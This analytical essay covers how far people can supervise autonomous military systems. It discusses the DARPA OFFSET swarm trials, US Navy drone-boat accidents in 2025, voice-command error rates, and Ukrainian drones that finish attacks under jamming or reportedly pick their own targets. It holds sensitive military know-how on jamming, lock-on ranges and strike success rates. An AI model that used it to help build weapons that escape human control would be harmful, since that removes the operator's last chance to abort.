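Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long a person can leave it alone. A common estimate of fan-out compares this with the time the person spends on the robot at each interaction:

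**vehicles per operator = (time a vehicle can work alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1**

Suppose a drone can search for 180 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 20 seconds to give one. While that drone searches, the operator can instruct nine others (180 ÷ 20), making ten drones in total.

If each drone also waits ten seconds at every interaction while the operator works out what it has been doing, each interaction takes 30 seconds and the estimate falls to seven drones (180 ÷ 30 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any prediction has to include such waits, which could lead to a system failure.

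The time a vehicle can work alone is also harder to define for a weapon than for a search robot. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases its equation on a robot's activity time, which is how long it works effectively without a new command. A loitering munition might circle for an hour without one, but its operator could not safely ignore it that long if civilians were moving below.

The estimate assumes that vehicles need the operator one at a time. If they need help at random moments instead, those moments will often overlap. In the first example, each drone needs the operator for 20 of every 200 seconds, or a tenth of the time. When one drone in a group of five needs help, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the other four does too. In a group of ten, the chance is 61 per cent. Each drone still waiting in the queue also adds to the next one's delay.

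The estimate fails in emergencies because they tend to have a common cause. If a gust of wind or a network failure affects all ten drones at once, the last one waits three minutes for the operator's attention. The operator of the munition described earlier had only 20 seconds to stop an attack. If three such munitions began to dive together and each took 20 seconds to check, an operator on the loop could check only one in time.

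Some research is more optimistic. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. It also finds that the order in which the person attends to the robots matters, since in simulated surveys the robots covered ground much faster under a better rule than first come, first served. But a survey robot that waits its turn loses only time, whereas a weapon that waits may lose its target or strike the wrong one. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a revised estimate that they say is more accurate.

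A more radical solution is to give orders to groups of vehicles. If an operator can manage seven vehicles, and software lets each order control 15 instead of one, the operator can manage 105 with the same attention. DARPA tried this in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme.

### Running a swarm with plays

OFFSET held its field exercises in mock towns that the US military uses for urban combat training. The robots were small wheeled vehicles and multi-rotor drones, most of them commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900. They had to search the town, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed markers called AprilTags, which a camera can read much like a barcode, stood for enemies, bombs, civilians and pieces of intelligence. In the simulated fighting, robots and tags could "neutralise" each other by Bluetooth.

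Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two people who took turns running one team's swarm. The programme called whoever was running it the swarm commander, although most of the job was an operator's. The operator stood in a cold cinder-block room, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Two hand controllers let the operator turn, enlarge and move the model. Pointing at a robot brought up its type, equipment, battery level and current task. Side panels listed the tasks in progress and the dangers found so far.

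The operator gave most orders as plays, which are pre-written group tactics. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, compares the operator to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. To search the outside of a building, for example, the operator pointed at the building and chose the play "Surveil". A program called the dispatcher then picked nearby robots with the right cameras. Each robot planned its own route, avoided obstacles and reported the tags it found. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place.

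Before each exercise, the team also wrote a mission plan that grouped many plays into phases. The operator started a phase with a single signal. On 16 November 2021, a plan with eight plays sent out most of the first wave. Later that morning, the operator prepared one play for nearly 60 vehicles.

The fan-out estimate does not count this preparation. Someone had to write the plays, map the buildings and rehearse the plan in a simulator. Other staff changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed messages by radio. OFFSET showed that one person could direct a large group, but that person had a sizeable support crew. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the work differently. A commander set objectives and changed the plan, a separate operator directly commanded the swarm, and an engineer monitored the condition of the robots.

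### How the researchers measured workload

Adams and her colleagues wanted to know how often the job became too much for one person. The operators wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the operator's mental effort and the demands on hearing, speech and the body. It added a figure for visual effort and combined all five into one score. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. A score of 25 or less counted as underload, which means having too little to do and also tends to hurt performance. About every ten minutes, the operators also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

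The software produced 12,181 usable scores over twelve shifts. Of these, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, and none showed underload. At one score every five seconds, the overload scores represent about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. IEEE Spectrum reported that operators were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time, but the figure varied widely between shifts.

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Share of scores in overload |
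|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14th, 08:00 | About 90 physical, others simulated | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 physical, 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | Up to 118 physical planned; many replaced by simulated ones | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 (two operators, one measured) | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0% |

The number of vehicles explains little of this. The highest share came from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles, which the team ran in a hotel conference room because of rain. The operator the researchers measured was not overloaded with the largest fleet, though a second operator was sharing the work. The second operator felt busier than usual, partly because of the extra talking and partly because it was sometimes unclear which of them had caused something on the screen.

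During the shift on 16 November, the score rose when the operator was trying to keep many robots moving or work out what state they were in. Visitors watched for the first 35 minutes, while the operator tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the scores in that period were in overload. The highest score of the whole exercise came at 10:07, when the operator was trying to find out which drones were stuck above the launch area and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The shift's longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, when the operator was again trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

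In both cases, the operators spent much of their effort finding out what the swarm was doing, which is a problem of situation awareness. Both also said that their workload rose when they had to choose vehicles individually instead of leaving the choice to the dispatcher. One operator felt "red lined" when naming each vehicle in every order, and one called choosing vehicles tedious and prone to error. Plays reduced the workload only when the operators could trust the software to carry them out.

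### When the robots failed

The same operator had a harder shift on 17 November. The wireless network that linked the swarm kept failing, and restarting it meant restarting every robot. The display software also crashed. The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, came while the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Few if any physical robots were moving at the time, so the fan-out estimate would have predicted a low workload.

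At about 13:31 the operator launched a mission plan with physical drones in gusty wind. Drones of an older model began to fall almost immediately. The team's main explanation is that the wind tilted them further than their software could correct, though a misconfigured sensor or a hardware fault may have been to blame. The operator's display was not receiving the robots' positions, and the operator could not issue orders until it did. As a result, the operator had no way to stop the swarm for about six minutes, until the recall of the older drones began at 13:37.

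On other shifts, robots blocked one another's paths as they left the crowded launch area, and the operator had to order some to move aside. In one attempt to send five drones against a target that needed several vehicles at once, only one took off. The positions on the display sometimes lagged by half a minute or more. One operator recalled, "We were flying blind." A drone moving at five metres a second travels 150 metres in half a minute, far enough to be over a different building from the one shown on the screen.

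The dispatcher also treated physical and simulated robots identically by design, so when the team mixed the two, it would assign either kind to a play. An operator once had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. The operator's attention was the crew's only protection against such a launch.

### What the OFFSET result supports

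Field data of this kind are rare. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, cite an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories. OFFSET's bad weather, long days and unreliable network make it more realistic than a computer simulation. Even so, the trial can't fully support the OFFSET paper's emphatic yes to the question in its title.

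Only two people took part, and both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. A soldier with a few weeks' training would probably find the job harder. The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November, the operator launched 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the shift's total reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones, which never blocked one another or crashed. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so far fewer than 100 vehicles would usually have been moving at once. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team had intended to bring at least 250 physical vehicles to the final exercise but had 183.

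The workload scores have a weakness as well. The researchers couldn't track the operators' eyes inside the headset, so they took visual effort from a model of a different job, supervising a single drone. They used its average value throughout, which means that the score could not rise when the screen became crowded. The missing part went into the total as follows:

**workload score = 100 × (measured part + assumed part) ÷ 70.4**

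If the assumed part was five points too low, every score was about seven points too low. The average score was 46.6, and individual scores typically varied by about six points either way. If the scores followed a bell curve, adding seven points would put about one in six above the overload threshold, instead of one in 32. The scores could also be too high, because stress raises heart rate and breathing, and the software seems to have mistaken some of the operators' stress for physical effort. The noise meter failed on every shift, so the researchers filled in most of its readings with estimates. The scores are a better guide to when the work became harder than to the exact share of time in overload.

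Being overloaded for an average of 3 per cent of the time might be harmless or serious, depending on when the overload occurs. Suppose an operator misses 10 per cent of a swarm's mistakes normally and 60 per cent when overloaded. If mistakes occur evenly throughout the shift, the operator misses 11.5 per cent. If half of them occur during the overloaded minutes, the operator misses 35 per cent. The events that overloaded the OFFSET operators, such as a lost network or an enemy disabling many robots, would also tend to cause mistakes in combat.

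OFFSET differs most from a real weapon in how it identifies targets. Robots could identify exactly what they had found by reading an AprilTag, so the operators did not need to decide whether a man on a roof was a sniper or a civilian. Adams and her colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could raise the workload. Live video might help an operator to check, but it was of little use outdoors in earlier OFFSET exercises because the pictures were poor and the network could not carry many of them.

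Approving each attack would take far more time than choosing plays. If each of 100 armed drones found one possible target every ten minutes, the swarm would find 600 an hour. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each could examine 180 an hour, so examining them all would take at least four operators working without breaks. A single operator could therefore supervise where such a swarm went, but could not make a considered decision about every engagement unless the drones found targets much less often.

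### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command. Reuters reported in August 2025 that these cost as much as a few million dollars each, whereas Ukraine's sea drones cost close to $250,000 and depend mainly on remote control. Many of the American boats came through Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones within two years. The Navy's main model was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a small speedboat made by BlackSea. Other companies supplied the software that let it navigate on its own. BlackSea's competitor Saronic made the Corsair.

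In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the account in The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them adrift and a hazard to other vessels. Crews worked through the night to tow them in and finished at nine the next morning. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that more than a dozen boats failed.

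Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril later published a statement acknowledging failures in tests of several products, including Lattice, and called them "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process", according to DroneXL (2025). This is a reasonable defence of testing, since it is better to find a fault off California than in a war, but it does not answer the sailors' complaint about how safely the test was run and what the company had told them.

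The next accident happened in June, at a harbour near the Port Hueneme naval base, and lasted three minutes. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces an account of it from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Towboats were pulling several GARCs out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. One GARC, which ran software from the defence company L3Harris, suddenly switched into autonomous mode. It had a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object, and it sped off while still tied to its towboat. It swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Then the GARC turned and headed towards him. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third towboat pulled the man out.

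A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent the boat a message that released the lock keeping it out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company, and that its software had shown it could control equipment from different manufacturers.

The operator's slip started the accident, but the design made it dangerous. The 80-metre rule prevents collisions in open water, but the boat could not keep that distance under tow if the rope was shorter than 80 metres, as it presumably was. The harder the boat drove away, the harder it pulled on the towboat. The rule does not explain why the boat later turned back, and Manson writes that the reason is still unclear. The captain, who was closest to the danger, had no way to take control of the boat. A small action in the wrong mode had a large effect, as it did with the Patriot battery whose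 launchers fired when they came to ready.

In July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat, flew over its deck and landed in the water. One boat was Saronic's and the other was BlackSea's. Video of the collision shows the second boat approaching from the right at high speed and riding up on a wave as it hit, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

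The software fault may explain only why one boat stopped, not why the other failed to avoid it. A moving boat should be able to avoid a stationary one no matter why it stopped, just as it should avoid a drifting fishing boat. The video does not show whether the moving boat's sensors missed the obstacle, its software chose a bad course or a person was steering.

### Software, operators and the connection between them

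A person with direct knowledge of the June and July accidents told Reuters that both resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The table shows what the evidence supports for each event.

| Event in 2025 | Software | Operator action | Connection between systems | Evidence |
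|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: boats idle | Boats running Lattice rejected inputs; sailors blamed the configuration | None reported | Possible, but not established | Sailors' report, seen by The Wall Street Journal |
| June: towboat capsizes | Distance rule stayed active under tow | Dock operator released the lock by mistake | A remote message could override the lock | Safety investigation, as Manson describes it |
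| July: boats collide | A fault preceded the collision | Some human error, not specified | Breakdown between onboard and outside software | Video and one unnamed source |

The June accident is the best explained, because an investigation identified the message that started it. The source's remark about poor communication between systems is the best explanation available for July, but one anonymous person's summary can't show which fault mattered most. The sailors' complaint about the configuration in May suggests that somebody had set up the software wrongly, which could be due to human error, poor design or both.

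Such connections can easily fail even when each supplier's software works. Suppose the autonomy software sends the boat a speed command every second, and the boat's own controller idles the engine after two seconds without a command, as a sensible precaution against a lost signal. The autonomy supplier then releases an update that improves the search function but sometimes leaves three seconds between commands, so the controller repeatedly idles the engine. Each company may find nothing wrong when testing its own product, because the fault appears only when both run together for long enough.

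Idling is also safe only if nothing else is nearby. In a group, a boat that stops becomes an obstacle for the others. If its last report gave a speed of 20 knots and the other boats still rely on that report, after 30 seconds they will expect it to be about 300 metres from its real position. The designers of a swarm have to plan how every other boat will respond when one stops, and it may be that no supplier is responsible for this. No public evidence shows that either of these faults caused the Navy's accidents, but both would fit the source's description.

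OFFSET ran into a mild version of the problem. In its last days, two teams ran their swarms in the same town, and one team's display also had to show the other's robots. The extra messages slowed the display. DARPA had given each team its own half of the town, so the two swarms did not have to coordinate. One of the operators said they had "largely ignored" the other team. That was sensible for a demonstration, but boats from different suppliers that are meant to fight together will have to coordinate.

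After the accident in June, engineers added a physical button to the drone boats to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. Rival companies also began sharing safety lessons. The button may be the most important change, because a mistaken message from the dock can no longer activate a boat that someone has locked by hand. The mode display can help a towboat captain notice trouble, but not stop it. Neither change helps once the boats are running autonomously at sea.

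The accidents led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, to indefinitely pause a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. By the August deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Manson writes that its creators were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel.

By 2026 some systems from different suppliers were passing information to one another. At the Lanternfish exercise, a sonar on Anduril's Seabed Sentry detected an underwater drone, and Lattice passed the drone's track to the Navy's own control system, where an operator saw it seconds later. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a company press release, states that this happened repeatedly. Passing a track to a screen is much simpler than coordinating a group of moving boats,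 and a supplier's list of successes does not give a failure rate.

### Giving orders by voice

Speech could replace some of the menus and pointing that tired the OFFSET operators. OFFSET's interface already used a computer voice to announce that a play had failed, but the operators gave their orders with hand controllers. Team members made spoken requests, such as a search of a particular building in the north-west corner, and the operators turned these into plays. Both operators said these conversations added to their workload, because they had to stop what they were doing, work out what the speaker wanted and return to the virtual town.

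A spoken command interface would give this job of interpretation to software. Suppose an operator says, "Search the building north of the school, but stay away from the school." A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns the text into a play. Other software matches "the school" to a building on the map, and the dispatcher chooses the drones. If each of these four steps is right 98 per cent of the time, all four are right about 92 per cent of the time:

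**0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.92**

About eight commands in 100 would therefore go wrong. When a play directs 15 drones, one wrong command could send all 15 to the wrong place. An operator who steers one drone at a time probably makes more mistakes, but each affects only one drone.

The number of words a speech recogniser gets right is a poor measure of this risk. At 95 per cent accuracy per word, a 12-word order would be transcribed perfectly only 54 per cent of the time. Most of the errors would be harmless, such as "a" for "the", but losing "stay away from" would reverse the order's meaning. A useful test would count how many commands produced the wrong play, place or group of drones, and how many of those errors the operator caught before anything moved. It would also need realistic noise. The valid readings from OFFSET's control room ranged from about 51 to 82 decibels, or from moderate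 rainfall to an alarm clock.

The operator can catch some errors if the system shows its interpretation before acting. If the operator catches nine in ten, fewer than one command in 100 goes wrong. If the operator is busy and catches only half, four in 100 go wrong. If the software has matched "the school" to the wrong building, a voice that repeats the order word for word will still sound correct. Highlighting the building and the drones' routes on the map would reveal the mistake, if the operator has time to look.

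## Ukraine's drones when the radio link is jammed

Most of Ukraine's attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies by radio while watching video from an onboard camera. Each carries explosives and destroys itself when it hits its target. In the American swarm trials, a network failure stopped the robots until somebody restarted the system, but a pilot in Ukraine who loses the link to an ordinary drone usually loses the drone. Developers have therefore added software that can finish the attack without the pilot.

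### Why the link fails near the target

An FPV drone needs two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to it and one carrying video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful:

**jamming strength ÷ command strength = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²**

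Suppose the jammer stands beside the target, ten kilometres from the pilot. Halfway there, the drone receives the pilot's commands and the jammer's noise at equal strength. One kilometre from the target, the noise is 81 times stronger. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control during the final approach, when steering matters most.

A drone can also lose its link without being jammed, for example when it dives behind a hill or below the radio horizon. In UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, says a steep dive can also cut off the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, by breaking its Starlink antenna's contact with the satellite.

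One solution is to connect the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Both armies turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025 while they struggled to make automatic guidance work, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The other solution is terminal guidance, software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight.

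### An attack on a warehouse

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had detected signs that a Russian drone team was using abandoned warehouses. Another pilot had attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but jammers stopped both. A pilot known as Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

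Lipa flew the drone high over the village and pointed one of its two cameras at the eastern side of a building. His navigator, Bober, compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the target. Lipa then flipped a switch, and the software took over. The link failed during the descent, but the drone continued to adjust its heading and speed, hit an outside wall and exploded. A second drone filmed the strike. It was unclear whether the explosion had harmed anyone inside.

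In its simplest form, a lock like this stores the part of the image the pilot has marked. In each new frame, the software looks for the area that best matches it and steers to keep that area in the centre. It does not need to identify the object as a warehouse. Because Lipa had selected the building, the Bumblebee was working as a semi-autonomous weapon system, even though it finished the attack by itself.

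| Stage of a typical attack with a lock | Who or what steers | Can the operator stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and flight to the area | Pilot | Yes |
| Search and choice of target | Pilot | Yes |
| Lock, with the link working | Software | Yes, if the design allows an override |
| Final run after the link fails | Software | No |

The same article describes a test of the override in western Ukraine. The company NORDA Dynamics makes the Underdog, a small module that adds a lock to other manufacturers' drones. A test pilot placed a cursor over a moving car and engaged the lock, and an unarmed drone dived at the windshield. Twice he took back control at the last moment and steered the drone away, which he could do only because the radio link was working.

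The operator can therefore abort only while commands still reach the drone, and the link may fail well before impact. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 80 seconds to reach a target that its pilot locks on to from 2,000 metres. If jamming cuts the link 500 metres from the target, the pilot can abort during the first 60 seconds but has no control for the last 20.

NORDA's early modules could lock on from only 400 metres, which in this example is inside the jammed area. By summer 2025, the fifth version of the software had extended the range to 2,000 metres. The longer range lets pilots attack targets behind stronger jammers. But if the link fails immediately after the lock, the drone flies beyond anyone's control for 80 seconds instead of 16.

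A drone that finds its own target gives the operator much less control. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that the operator guides to an area, where it searches for a target by itself. If it also attacks what it finds without the operator's approval, it is an autonomous weapon system. The operator has chosen an area and perhaps a type of object, and may lose the last chance to abort before any target appears.

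### How much does terminal guidance improve the hit rate?

The most detailed figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Bondar puts the drones' success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. The software guides the drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

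Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She does not say in her summary who measured the rates, over how many flights or against what targets, and manufacturers have an interest in a high figure. She describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the cautious end of the ranges. A rise from 20 to 70 per cent is 3.5-fold, but a rise from 10 to 80 per cent is eightfold.

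The report adds that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may just restate the same estimate, because a 12 per cent success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75 per cent rate means about 1.3.

It also matters which flights are counted. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that units had trouble even getting quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target.

 

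If only 60 of every 100 drones launched get close enough to lock on, and 75 per cent of those hit, the hit rate for all launches is 45 per cent. Bondar's higher figure may apply only to the drones that reached the final approach.

"Success" is loosely defined too. Bondar writes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on a specific point. The figures also don't measure how often the pilot chose the wrong target. A drone that accurately strikes a civilian van its pilot mistook for a military one could still count as a success.

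Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than drones flown by skilled pilots. The software could still improve results greatly on average, because it helps most when the pilot is inexperienced or the link is poor. Measuring the gain properly would require sending the same pilots against the same targets under the same jamming, with and without the lock. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that terminal guidance helps a great deal under jamming, but not to rely on a particular figure for how much.

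Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, or 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built, and Bondar estimated that it wanted half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance. Two million ordinary drones with a 15 per cent success rate would score 300,000 hits. If half of them had AI guidance and a 75 per cent success rate, the total would be 900,000, or three times as many. Breaking Defense (2025) therefore overstated the effect when it called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

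Ukraine does not seem to have reached that share in 2025. In December, The New York Times reported that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. By then, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on short-range quadcopters and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

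### How locks and recognition fail

In January 2024, combat footage showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War does not give a cause. The debris may have briefly matched the stored image better than the vehicle did, which can happen when dust, shadow or a change of angle alters a target's appearance. In this case the mistake wasted a drone, but in a village street it could send one into a parked civilian car.

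NORDA's test avoided many of these difficulties. The car was alone, in daylight and always in view, with no branches or power lines in the way. The manufacturer quoted by the institute said drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Bondar gives much longer recognition ranges, averaging one kilometre in combat and reaching two in the best conditions.

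Different cameras may explain the gap. Suppose a cheap camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres, the picture covers a width of 1,000 metres, so a six-metre vehicle takes up about four pixels. At 100 metres, it takes up about 19. A lens with a narrower field of view enlarges the vehicle but shows less of its surroundings, including anyone walking towards it.

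Decoys create a different problem, because the software can follow one perfectly. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. In her summary, Bondar credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage, but in her chapter on target recognition she lists them among the most pressing difficulties, along with fog, snow, darkness and dense towns. Both may be true, since software can learn to reject a familiar decoy and still accept a new one. In October 2026, the headline of LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) still included the question of whether it was realistic to deceive the guidance.

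Similar vehicles are harder still, because identifying the type of vehicle correctly may not be enough to decide whether to attack. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. Soldiers and civilians both travel in minivans, and both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, so the software may identify a vehicle correctly without establishing who is in it or which side it belongs to. When a pilot locks the drone onto a target, the pilot makes that judgment and may have other information, such as where the vehicle came from. A drone that searches for targets alone has only the information its designers and commander gave it.

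### Updating software during the war

Ukraine's developers can respond to such failures quickly because they have a steady supply of combat footage. A defence ministry team called Avengers collects video from cameras and drones and has standard rules for labelling the objects in it. Approved companies can train their software on selected parts of the footage inside a protected system, without removing the sensitive data. A drone maker can ask for footage from the same altitude and type of camera as its own product.

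The team also keeps a set of test images that are not in the training data. If a program has learned to recognise a particular Russian tank, the test images show that tank in other colours, under a net or hidden in bushes. By June 2026, more than 100 companies had access to combat footage through the Dataroom of Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology platform, according to a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). They were using it to train software that hunts enemy drones.

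Units give developers feedback as well as footage. NORDA used reports from pilots at the front, and ZIR asks new pilots what they find difficult. Developers prefer small programs that recognise a few things well, partly because these run on cheap chips and take less time to retrain. Updates can be quick for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings, and they then update every sensor remotely.

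Fast updating is necessary because the enemy adapts. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device became obsolete within three months. An army that took a year to approve each change would send its pilots out with equipment that no longer worked. The Patriot crew at Dhahran in 1991 had the opposite problem, because a correction existed but did not reach them in time.

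But a short cycle leaves little time for testing. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a new version loses its lock in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks. That takes about 300 test runs without a lost lock, or a month at ten runs a day. If a new version appears every month, the developer finishes testing each one just as the next replaces it. Regression tests on recorded video are much faster, but they cannot show how a drone behaves once its own movements change what the camera sees. For this reason, peacetime approval systems, including the American one, require new tests after significant changes.

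Combat provides many more trials, but when jamming cuts the link, it also cuts off the video, so a developer may never learn what happened in the attacks where the software was entirely on its own. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that such drones may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes it harder to investigate a possible violation of the law. The pilots at Borysivka knew the result of their attack because a second drone was watching. Without a second drone, a lock that drifted to the wrong building would look much like any other lost signal.

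Training has also become shorter. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which is a great advantage for an army short of skilled pilots. But half an hour is too short to learn when a lock is likely to fail, even if it is enough to learn how to engage one. Pilots who rely on the software also get less practice at the manual flying they need when the lock fails. Patriot crews had a similar gap in their training in 2003.

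What operators learn can go out of date within weeks. Suppose a unit has some modules that lock on from 400 metres and others that lock on from 2,000. A pilot who expects the longer range but has picked up an older module will fly into the jamming before locking on and lose the drone. A less obvious mistake is to expect an old version's faults from a new one. A pilot who knows that the old version often loses moving cars may watch closely for that on each run. If an update fixes this but makes the software more easily confused by parked vehicles, the pilot will be watching for the wrong failure. A short note listing what changed and what became worse would help, if the developer knows.

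### Which drones select their own targets?

There is strong evidence that Ukraine uses drones that can lock onto a target. The New York Times followed the technology for 18 months, both in development and at the front, and soldiers, manufacturers and officials all describe it. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a private group that examines captured weapons, have also found AI-enhanced Russian drones. There is much weaker evidence that either side uses drones that choose what to attack.

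| Reported use | What the drone is supposed to do | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Ten quadcopters search for people and vehicles and attack them | One Ukrainian developer; Kyiv has not confirmed it |
| Russian swarm drone, May 2025 | Detects, selects and strikes targets without final approval | A Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist |
| Ukrainian GOGOL-M "mother drone", May 2025 | Carries two FPV drones up to 300 km and finds targets for them | Its maker and a government minister |
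| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Drones that lose their signal follow a planned route, and their warheads arm when they detect a target | The Ukrainian government |

The claim about Chasiv Yar became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, said that Ukrainian forces had sent out ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" with no video link or other connection. Tom's Hardware reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and that the victims were taken to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If the account is accurate, these were autonomous weapons that killed people. But nobody saw the attacks through the drones' cameras, so the later inspection could not prove what had killed the soldiers or what the software had recognised. Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones would kill everything they saw, which would make them unsuitable for any area where civilians or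 wounded soldiers might be present.

Accounts of Ukraine's rules differ. Small Wars Journal writes that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Read literally, that would ban the target locks its forces openly use. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final targeting of humans, which fits Ukrainian practice better. It adds that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules.

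The specialist cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of the reported swarm drones a day, in groups of two to six, with coloured wings to help them recognise one another. The institute treated the drones as being in trials. Observers on the ground can count flights more easily than they can tell whether an operator approved a strike. Wreckage can show that a drone has a camera and a powerful computer, but not how its owners had set it up. This evidence dates from 2025 and does not establish how widely Russia uses such drones now.

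Evidence from 2026 suggests that people still choose most of Ukraine's targets. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that pilots still fly the drones by hand toward the target and neural networks steer the last part. Zhluktenko says every system now on the battlefield has a human in the loop "to a significant extent". That wording leaves room for exceptions, and The New York Times had already reported that some weapons could identify targets at the end of a flight without human involvement.

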